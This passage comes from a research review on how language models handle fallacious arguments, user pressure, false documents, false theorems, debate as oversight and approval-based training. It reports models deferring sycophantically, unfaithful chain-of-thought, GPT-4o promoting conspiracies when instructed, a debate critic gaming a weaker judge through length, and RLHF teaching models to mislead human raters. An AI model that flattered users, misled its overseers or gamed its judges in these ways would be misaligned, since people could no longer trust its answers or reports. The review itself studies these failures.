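where V is the set of questions that passed the first two steps. An expression of uncertainty counts as resistance. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 600 of those survive the bare claim. If it avoids the wrong answer to 450 of them after three arguments, its LFR@3 is 450/600, or 75 per cent.

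Because V depends on the model, the models are not scored on the same questions. A model that accepts most bare claims is then tested only on the facts it holds most firmly, which should raise its later score. The true differences between weak and strong models may therefore be larger than the published ones.

### Which fallacies worked

Shen and colleagues report that average resistance in the Llama 3.1 family rose from 59.75 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 70.38 at 70 billion and 77.17 at 405 billion. The first figure appears to contain a misprint. The averages for the four sets of questions imply about 61.8 per cent, and the difference comes from one entry, for red herrings, that is 20 points too low. Resistance still rises substantially with size whichever figure is used.

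The table gives LFR@3 in per cent for some of the fallacies. Each figure is the average of the paper's separate results for the four sets of questions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 26.4 | 20.3 | 29.4 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Straw man | 43.6 | 45.4 | 57.1 | 78.1 | 85.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 58.5 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 66.9 | 80.2 |
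| Slippery slope | 75.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 87.9 |
| All ten fallacies | 61.8 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 84.2 | 89.4 |

Equivocation misled all three Llama models most of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly resisted it. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, especially on a set of questions drawn from Google searches, where its resistance was 39.2 per cent, compared with between 71 and 79 per cent on the other three sets. GPT-3.5 averaged only about 40 per cent against the same fallacy.

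DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average on that set of search questions, at 90.36 per cent. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 79.17 per cent and GPT-4 scored 91.08 per cent, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the questions.

Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models are more vulnerable to "distraction and distortion" than to flawed reasoning is doubtful. They count red herrings and personal attacks as distractions, but the largest Llama model resisted these about 89 and 90 per cent of the time, about as often as it resisted most of the reasoning fallacies. They also place appeals to authority in one group when defining the fallacies and in the other when reporting the results. The evidence for this greater vulnerability comes almost entirely from equivocation and straw man arguments. Both can change what a question seems to mean, so a model might choose the "wrong" option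 because it is answering a different question.

### Forged facts in the arguments

LoFa's second step removes models that accept a bare claim, but the arguments in the third step contain invented facts as well as bad logic. The researchers used a model they call the pseudoscientist to generate plausible facts supporting each false claim, then gave these facts to the models that wrote the arguments. For the question about the crust, the invented fact was a process in which silicon atoms trap oxygen in "ghost orbitals", making oxygen look more common than it is.

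A model that believed this would have a reason to answer "silicon", and its mistake would be about chemistry. LoFa has no arguments that use the forged facts without the fallacy, or the fallacy without the forged facts. It also has no sound arguments, and it presents the bare claim only once but can present arguments three times. Its scores therefore measure resistance to persistent, misleading argument and don't isolate the effect of a fallacy. All ten arguments about a question draw on the same true and forged facts, though, so the differences between fallacies suggest that the kind of argument matters.

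The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones. Even then, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step on the search questions raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, though its resistance to appeals to authority fell by 1.87 points.

### The same argument from a user and in a comparison

LoFa always presents its arguments as coming from a user. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether this matters. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where two models reasoned to different answers. In the first condition, the user presented one model with the other's argument as a rebuttal after it had answered. In the second condition, the model saw the question with its own earlier argument and the other model's side by side, and chose the more accurate one.

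In one question, someone responds to an argument with a sarcastic "Yeah, right" and the model must name the fallacy. Llama 4 Maverick chose "appeal to indignation". It was then challenged with an argument from DeepSeek-V3 that supported the correct answer, "horse laugh", which means mocking an argument without answering it. The challenge was right in roughly half of the cases, and the model was right in the other half. This makes it possible to compare how models respond to good and bad arguments, which LoFa does not allow.

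The table shows how often models accepted the challenge, in per cent.

| | Wrong challenge, as rebuttal | Wrong challenge, in comparison | Right challenge, as rebuttal | Right challenge, in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 | 80.6 | 55.6 |
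| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |

Seven of the eight models accepted a challenge more often when it was presented as a rebuttal than when it was presented in a comparison, while GPT-4o mini did so less often. Every model accepted correct challenges more often than incorrect ones, so none was agreeing with whatever it read.

GPT-4.1 accepted both right and wrong challenges about ten points more often when the argument was presented as the user's rebuttal than when it appeared in the comparison. The gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed, from 26.3 points in the comparison to 25.5 as a rebuttal. The model became more willing to agree but not noticeably worse at telling which challenge was right, much as plausibility made models more likely to call a syllogism valid. In Llama 3.3 the gap shrank from 26.3 points to 11.3, but Llama accepted over 90 per cent of right challenges,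 which left little room for a gap.

The models also accepted fewer wrong challenges when the rebuttals contained less reasoning. On average, the eight models accepted 45.2 per cent with the full argument, 34.3 per cent when Kim and Khashabi cut half of the sentences, and 16.4 per cent when they left only the answer. Length alone may explain some of the persuasion. But when another model graded 319 pairs of arguments for quality, the rebuttals that succeeded tended to score higher than those that failed. The grades overlapped heavily, and the grader may have given arguments higher marks for reaching the right answer.

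Yet the most effective rebuttal contained no reasoning. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", the models accepted 75.7 per cent of wrong challenges and 92.9 per cent of right ones. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the rebuttal's casual, assertive tone. But unlike the casual rebuttal, the formal ones also asked the model to assess the challenge alongside its earlier analysis. A model might also treat "should be" as a correction from someone who has the answer key. Whatever the cause, a bare assertion could change most answers, so LoFa's second step is necessary.

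### Arguments about disputed questions

The bad arguments in these tests support false answers, but one-sided arguments can shift a model's answer even when every statement in them is true. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side, and checked that the arguments were relevant and contained no false information.

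OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered yes to 4 of the 30 questions at first, and to 18 after reading the arguments as a block of text. Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 to 13. The shift depended on the form of the question. When the prompt asked the models to confirm a viewpoint with yes or no, they almost always declined to take a side, with or without arguments.

Cisneros-Velarde then replaced the arguments with ones written for other questions, and the models answered yes less often. He concludes that the content of the arguments mattered and that sycophancy does not explain the shift. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because relevant arguments also indicate what the user thinks. A list of reasons why an empire did harm suggests that the user wants a particular answer, while a list of unrelated reasons does not.

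Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, calls a similar effect sycophancy. She asked four models to rate their agreement with 62 political statements on a five-point scale, and gave them arguments for or against. When the argument came after the model's first answer, arguments against a statement moved the ratings by about 1 to 1.4 points on average. The ratings changed readily on whether charity is better than social security, but hardly at all on racial superiority or whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public.

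Neither study can show that the models reasoned badly. After reading five true points for one side and none for the other, moving towards that side may be a reasonable response to the evidence, though a careful reader would ask what the other side says. Kaur had no comparison like Kim and Khashabi's, in which the same argument is not presented as coming from a user.

### Documents that contradict what a model knows

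A related test gives more recent models a prompt containing a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 86 university-level questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. For each question, another model expanded a wrong answer into a convincing document.

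When the prompt contained such a document, the models gave the document's wrong answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on their own knowledge most often. The models also did better on FaithEval, an older set of questions paired with false documents that contradict common sense more openly. Similarly, models resisted the planted claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law but accepted subtler errors.

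Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers mentioned the conflict to the user, and only about a third did. Models that mentioned it usually, but not always, kept the right answer. The researchers therefore distinguish silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without comment, from flagged adoption, in which it mentions the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen often noted the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the answer. Claude flagged more conflicts in its answers than in its reasoning.

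In a second experiment, the models had to use the documents for a practical task, such as drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The equal-transit-time explanation is one of the more plausible errors, so a model asked to turn a flawed pilot's manual into a lesson might copy the explanation without comment.

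These experiments show that models newer than those in LoFa still follow false text in a prompt. But a document full of invented findings is a different challenge from a fallacious argument, because its reasoning can be valid even though the findings are false.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, come closer to testing whether models can judge arguments. Their prompts contain conflicting texts. In what they call inferential conflicts, the texts disagree because of their reasoning. For example, two texts reason from the same patient's symptoms to different diagnoses because one of them takes a wrong step. The model has to find the right conclusion.

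Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 44.3 per cent of the inferential conflicts correctly, GPT-5 43.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.4 per cent. All three scored higher, between 62 and 68 per cent, when the texts disagreed because one was out of date. The inferential conflicts combine several kinds of question with different numbers of possible answers, so there is no single baseline for guessing. Some questions also include extra statements that the researchers added to disrupt a logical argument. Still, scores this low suggest that near-perfect results on syllogisms do not carry over to longer arguments that compete in the same prompt.

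The order of texts in a prompt is another obstacle. When Yang and colleagues asked models to summarise texts about different people or things with the same name, the first text accounted for 69 per cent of the measured influence on the summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Written reasoning does not reliably protect models against pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that five reasoning models, tested on questions about images, gave in within their written reasoning as well as in their answers. On one set of medical images, this happened in up to 95.7 per cent of cases under repeated pressure. Longer reasoning did not consistently help, and the form of the pressure mattered more than its strength.

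### Whether the right answer is lost or overridden

When a model gives in to a prompt, it may have stopped representing the right answer, or it may still represent that answer but output something else. It is hard to tell which from its replies. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two models sorted 5,000 responses into five classes, including three kinds of sycophancy. Each classified about 58 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and neither could cleanly separate the kinds of sycophancy. Researchers have therefore looked at models' internal activations.

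In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". To find where the opinion took effect, they copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. If this restored the right answer, the activations at that layer had been carrying the opinion's influence.

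The score for each layer was

(Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ opinion)

Δ is the model's preference for the right answer over the user's answer, measured before the model converts its scores to probabilities. "Plain" and "opinion" refer to the two original runs, and "patched" refers to the run with copied activations. A score of 0 means copying changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

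In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the score began to rise around layer 12 of 32, but the model selected an answer only from layer 17. As a check, Chen and colleagues swapped the letters on two of the options, which made B the correct answer. Copying activations then had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore reached the last position in the prompt several layers before the model selected its answer.

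A few attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, brought the user's opinion there. Other heads in later layers retrieved the answer, which was the correct one when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's when it did. When the researchers switched off the earlier heads in Llama, most of the sycophancy disappeared and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly fell. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

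On this evidence, the model still had the knowledge it needed, but the opinion redirected the lookup to the wrong option. This differs slightly from finding the right answer and then overriding it. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier study that described sycophancy as a late override of an already correct representation. Chen and colleagues found something more like this when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an alternative. In that case, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another one. Whether the model overrides a correct answer or looks up the wrong one may therefore depend on how the user objects.

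Chen and colleagues studied stated opinions rather than arguments. Shen and colleagues studied fallacious arguments, but their account of how such arguments change a model's answer rests on two failures by the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with one case of resistance for comparison. In one failure, the model changed its answer from oxygen to silicon, and in the other, it changed the host of the 2022 World Cup from Qatar to Brazil. Shen and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into the likeliest next word. Up to layer 19, the words were unrelated to the answer. From about layer 20 to 25, they were words such as "None" and "neither", and after that the likeliest word was the wrong answer.

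Shen and colleagues interpret the middle stage as a conflict between the model's knowledge and the argument. Two failures cannot establish this, and "neither" might have another cause, such as the format of the question. The method also detects only information that is already in a form the model could output. Chen and colleagues found that it missed the user's opinion in the early layers, so the right answer could also have been present but undetected.

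Yang and colleagues used the activations of two open models, including the same Llama, to distinguish prompts with conflicting texts from other prompts. This is some evidence that models register a conflict even when they fail to resolve it. But noticing that two texts disagree is easier than knowing which is right. In Lampinen and colleagues' role-play conversations, the internal signal for truth reversed, so it isn't safe to assume that a model always still represents the right answer internally.

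### When it is reasonable to defer

A model is sometimes right to give way to a user. The user may know about events after the model's training data ends, or about private matters such as the wing of their own model aeroplane. A document in the prompt may also be newer or more expert than what the model learned. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on LoFa, but users could not correct its mistakes.

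How far to defer depends on how reliable the objection is. If an objection is the only new evidence, Bayes' rule gives

odds of being right after it = odds before × P(objection | right) / P(objection | wrong)

Suppose a model is 90 per cent likely to be right, which is odds of 9 to 1. An expert user disputes 60 per cent of its wrong answers but only 5 per cent of its right ones. After an objection, the odds are 9 × 0.05/0.60, or 0.75, so the model is now more likely wrong than right. If a less careful user disputes 30 per cent of its right answers, the odds are 4.5, and the model should keep its answer. (These figures are invented.)

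Models seem to make a rough distinction of this kind, since all of those tested by Kim and Khashabi gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Whether they distinguish well enough depends on how often the user is right. With full rebuttals, the models accepted 66.4 per cent of right challenges and 45.2 per cent of wrong ones on average. If a is the share of disputes in which the model was right to begin with, accepting challenges at these rates changes its accuracy by

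66.4 × (1 − a) − 45.2 × a

percentage points. This is zero when a is about 0.6. So if the model was right in more than 60 per cent of disputes, listening to users in this way would make it less accurate. For the rebuttal "The answer should be C", the limit is about 55 per cent. In the side-by-side comparison it is about 64 per cent, which supports Kim and Khashabi's advice to ask for a comparison in a new conversation when a user wants to settle a dispute.

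The excuse that the user may have better evidence is weakest in mathematics and logic. A deduction problem states all its premises, so the user has no private information that could change what follows. ChatGPT's failures on Wang and colleagues' deduction problems are therefore harder to defend than a modern model's acceptance of a false document about economics. A reader given the economics document could reasonably take the task to be answering from it, as in a school comprehension exercise.

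A model can also follow a document and still point out where it may be wrong. If a student pastes in a page of a pilot's manual and asks why the air moves faster over the wing, the model can report that the manual gives equal transit times as the reason and add that smoke tests contradict this. The models in Luo and colleagues' study left out this kind of correction in about two-thirds of their answers.

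## Arguing for an assigned side

Models will also argue for a conclusion simply because someone tells them to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The model followed instructions to argue for the theory in 97 per cent of conversations and instructions to argue against it in 99 per cent.

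GPT-4o may still have a view about conspiracy theories, just as a barrister can argue for a client they privately think is guilty. A model without a view should argue the true and false sides equally easily and equally well, and should not favor either case when it later judges them. The later judgments are the most informative of these signs, because a model might write a better case for the truth only because its training text contains more good material on that side, and a model with a firm view might still argue both sides equally well.

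### The role-play account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots without attributing views to them. Before the conversation starts, the model receives a hidden text that introduces a helpful assistant and shows how it talks. The model plays the assistant by continuing this text in a way that fits its training data. The user can steer it into other roles, and the training data contains many, including the rejected lover and the rogue computer of science fiction.

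Shanahan and colleagues find the comparison with an actor misleading in one respect, because an actor prepares a single part in advance, while a model keeps open every character that fits the conversation so far. The range narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives consistent answers without having chosen one, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object.

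In the strongest form of this account, a model has no view behind the roles it plays. Shanahan and colleagues write that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". If so, a chatbot says Paris is the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would say so. If it names an out-of-date World Cup winner, it would be neither lying nor honestly mistaken, because it has no beliefs. There would also be no fact about which explanation of lift a model accepts, only about what the teacher, the pupil or the assistant would say.

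The game is weak support for such a strong conclusion. It shows that a model need not commit to an arbitrary choice, such as whether the secret object is a candle or a teapot. The choice between explanations of lift is not arbitrary, because evidence favours one over another. A model also needs information about what is true to play experts as well as cranks. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a small model apparently computed both the true and the false answer, whichever speaker it was imitating.

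Shanahan and colleagues allow for this reply. They take no position on what a model represents internally, and they credit the underlying model with at least the combined abilities of its characters. They were writing about models that had not been post-trained. They also note that a hidden monologue would let a chatbot choose an object at the start of the game, and today's reasoning models write something like that monologue before they answer.

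Costello and colleagues' results are a more direct reply. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, 22.8 per cent of its checkable claims were false, compared with 4.5 per cent when it argued against them. The researchers then repeated the experiment with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in favour of the theories fell to 5.9 per cent, while the number of checkable claims per conversation hardly changed. GPT-4o could evidently have avoided most of the falsehoods in the first place. (Another model did the fact-checking, so an error that both models accepted would not have counted.)

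A defender of the strongest account can call this a switch from a dishonest role to an honest one. But a model can play the honest role only if it has information about which claims are false. Whether that information counts as a view depends partly on how "view" is defined. Experiments can establish whether the information is available in every role, and the reversed truth signal in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations gives reason to doubt that it is.

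### When the wording of a question picks the side

The wording of a question can lead a model to argue for one side even when nobody has assigned it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions that should have opposite answers, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" When asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, giving reasons such as India being in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

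The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten written-out answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as contradictory only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the mistakes followed a general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. The rates were:

| Model | Contradictory pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
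| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04 |

The models often changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models leaned towards an answer and then produced reasons for it, because activations recorded before the reasoning began contained part of the bias. They acknowledge that the wording may instead have affected which facts the models recalled.

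These rates are evidence against the idea that models generally argue for whatever a question suggests, since a model that always did so would contradict itself on nearly every pair. The wording may matter most when a model's initial belief is weak. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that in such cases the model's explanations are more likely to misrepresent its reasoning.

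Arcuschin and colleagues also found cases in hard mathematics where a model used a plainly illogical step to reach its conclusion, then classified the step as illogical when asked about it separately. They counted only such cases, so the finding shows that a model can write a bad step it is able to reject, but not how often models can reject the bad steps they write.

### Proofs of false theorems

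A request for a proof assigns a side more firmly, because it implies that the statement is true. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make them false but plausible. One original problem asks for all functions with a certain property, and the only one is the function that is always zero. The altered version asks for a proof that another such function exists. The table gives the percentage of false statements that models claimed to prove. The last two columns cover only problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model had solved the original.

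| Model | All problems | Proofs, original solved | Proofs, original unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.5 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| o4-mini | 46.3 | 37.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.9 | 55.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1 | 57.3 | 70.5 |

Most models accepted more false statements when they could not solve the original problem, so that inability probably explains some of these proofs. But GPT-5 also "proved" a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it had solved. Telling models to check the statement first reduced how often they did this, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.4 percentage points.

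To rule out the possibility that models sincerely believed the false statements, Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove the opposite of each one. It attempted to do so 97.7 per cent of the time, and they conclude that it was deferring to the user. But a model with no view on the statements would also attempt any proof it was asked for. To show that the model could tell the true statements from the false ones, they would have needed to find that its proofs of the true statements were correct, or that it preferred them to its proofs of the false ones.

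Another of their experiments comes closer to this. Two Qwen models each wrote four answers to a false statement, then picked the one they judged best. This reduced the rate of false proofs by 5.3 points in the small model and 8.4 points in the large one. Both still often chose a false proof over a truthful answer, so their judgment of their own arguments was only slightly better than their first attempts.

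*Euston* (2026), which describes a method for reducing false proofs, attributes them to training that rewards models for answering but not for declining to answer. It also warns that a model can pass a test made up only of false statements by rejecting everything.

Newer models do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a regularly updated test based on claims that recent research papers have refuted. A model scores 3 points for pointing out that the claim is false, 2 for admitting that it has no proof or has changed the claim, 1 for changing the claim without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved it. In 168 responses on the August 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It called the statement false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. These results are not directly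 comparable with those from BrokenMath, because BrokenArXiv's prompt asks models to "try to" prove the claim, which makes it easier to admit failure.

The October scores appear below as percentages of the maximum, beside scores on a companion test of research questions with definite answers. A model that always declined to give a proof would score 66.7 on the false claims.

| Model | Questions with an answer | False claims |
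|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0 | 39.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3 | 49.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored high on answerable questions, so they probably don't just reject everything. Gemini 4 Argon was better than Opus at finding answers but far worse at handling false claims, so a model that is good at mathematics may still accept a false premise in the request.

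### Debates between a true and a false side

In a debate experiment, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who is less capable or less well informed picks one. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If both debaters are copies of the same model, the share of debates won by the side arguing for the correct answer measures that side's advantage, and 50 per cent means no advantage.

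The early results were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. A model judge chose the correct answer in 76 per cent of debates and human judges did so in 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without a debate. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. When a single model argued for one answer, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

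Part of this advantage came from a program that marked which quotations were genuine, so a debater with the true answer could show the judge evidence from the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate always led to more accurate judgments than a single advocate did. But on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

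Debate can still help human judges when no text is hidden from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 little-known scientific and technological questions. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, but did not improve after they heard a single advocate. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6 per cent from 50 per cent. Another group reached 63.0 per cent after reading the debates, so the true side probably has an advantage, though a much smaller one than in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

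Model judges gained less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Four other commercial models showed no statistically clear change. Many of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left little room for improvement, but Gemma's result suggests that a debate can also lead a weak judge to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

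The researchers had to instruct the debaters to keep to consistent lines of argument because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words. Such drift would suggest that both sides are not equally easy for a model to argue, but the researchers did not measure how often it happened.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another, the critic, freely chose whether to agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic raised a combined score for how well a judge recognises right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, but gained nothing for the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from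 wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Arguing for the truth can also stop being an advantage if the judge rewards something else, such as length. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. With a limit, the model's accuracy on the problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for training without a critic.

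When a single advocate faces no opponent, arguing for the true side may not be more persuasive. In Costello and colleagues' experiment without an instruction to make only accurate claims, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. With the instruction, the rise shrank to 4.6 points while the fall was still 11.0. The true side was more persuasive when the model had to keep to accurate claims, but without that restriction, listeners did not discount inaccurate claims enough to give the true side a clear advantage.

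### Arguing against its own opinion

In most debates, the researchers know which side is true but not which side the model would choose. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models. They repeated and reworded each question, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then argued both sides before a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

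All four models won more often when they argued for their own opinion. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's opinion as clearer and more relevant. If the models had no view, the two sides should have been equal on both measures.

However, the difference may come from the sides themselves rather than the models' attachment to them. The judge chose the same side in about 78 to 86 per cent of repeated trials on a question, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, they would win more often when defending those opinions, even if they argued both sides equally well. An unpopular side may also need more explanation, which GPT-5 could have mistaken for quality. Since the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether arguing for the true side helps.

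When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own opinion if the researchers described a judge who disagreed with it. Without such a description, they rarely did. A barrister with private opinions might behave this way, but the behavior also fits a model whose default role has opinions.

### Making mistakes on purpose

Models can easily write bad arguments. Models wrote the arguments in Shen and colleagues' LoFa test after being told to commit a particular fallacy. But a model can repeat a familiar fallacy from its training text without being able to identify what is wrong with it. Inserting one new error into otherwise correct work is a better test.

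Petrov and colleagues' false theorems partly fit this description. GPT-5 mini wrote them, with instructions to make each one false in a way that would be hard to notice. But it was given the original solution, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined the results and discarded the poor ones. The model therefore had help finding where a small change would make a statement false.

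Imitating a student's misconception is harder, because the model must apply a false rule in the right place and reason correctly everywhere else. For example, a model imitating a student who believes that air takes the same time to pass over and under a wing should calculate that air over a surface 5 per cent longer moves 5 per cent faster, and then use Bernoulli's equation correctly. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) introduces a training method that matches wrong answers with the misconceptions that would produce them. The method made models better at predicting a student's wrong answer from a given misconception, and at inferring the misconception from the answer.

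A model learns a misconception only if its training shows where the error occurs. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models did not acquire misconceptions from wrong final answers alone, however many they were trained on. A model trained on a single misconception applied it outside the right context. One trained on many misconceptions learned them without becoming less accurate when asked for correct solutions, which suggests that it could keep the false rules separate from the true ones.

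A convincing imitation should also respond realistically to teaching. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes that a simulated student should correct an answer only if the teacher's feedback addresses the misconception behind it. The pupil in the wing example should change their mind after watching smoke reach the trailing edge sooner above the wing than below it. A reminder that faster air has lower pressure should make no difference, because the pupil already accepts that. If a model playing the pupil gives the correct explanation in both cases, it has probably dropped the role to agree with the teacher.

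## Learning to check reasoning after pretraining

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing an argument as its author would have. Post-training can reward it for arguing well, provided that a person or a program can recognise a good argument. Developers mainly reward answers that people approve of or answers that pass a check, such as a comparison with a known result. These two rewards can conflict when a mistake is persuasive, because people may approve of an answer that fails the check.

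### One training step with each reward

A cyclist rides 12 kilometres uphill at 12 kilometres per hour, then rides back down at 24. The ride up takes an hour and the ride down half an hour, so the cyclist covers 24 kilometres in an hour and a half, an average of 16 kilometres per hour. A tempting solution averages 12 and 24 to get 18, which is wrong because the cyclist spends twice as long at the lower speed.

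In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program gives each one a reward r. Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. In simplified form, the push on solution i is

push(i) = r(i) − average r

The answer check compares the final number with 16. Approval is harder to automate, because people can't rate every solution during training. Developers therefore collect a sample of human ratings and train a reward model to predict how people would rate new answers. Suppose the raters were in a hurry and liked confident writing. With invented ratings, one step looks like this:

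| Solution | Answer | Approval | Push from approval | Answer check | Push from answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, averages the speeds | 18 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Clumsy, averages the speeds | 18 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Clear, divides distance by time | 16 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Terse, divides distance by time | 16 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1 | +0.5 |

The approval reward favours the fluent wrong solution over the clear right one. The answer check makes both wrong solutions less likely, but it rewards the terse solution as much as the clear one, so it does not teach clear explanation. Neither reward identifies the step where the reasoning fails.

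### What approval teaches

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether approval rewards have this effect on real people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program.

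Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their work more often. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong work, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work accepted before (%) | Wrong work accepted after (%) |
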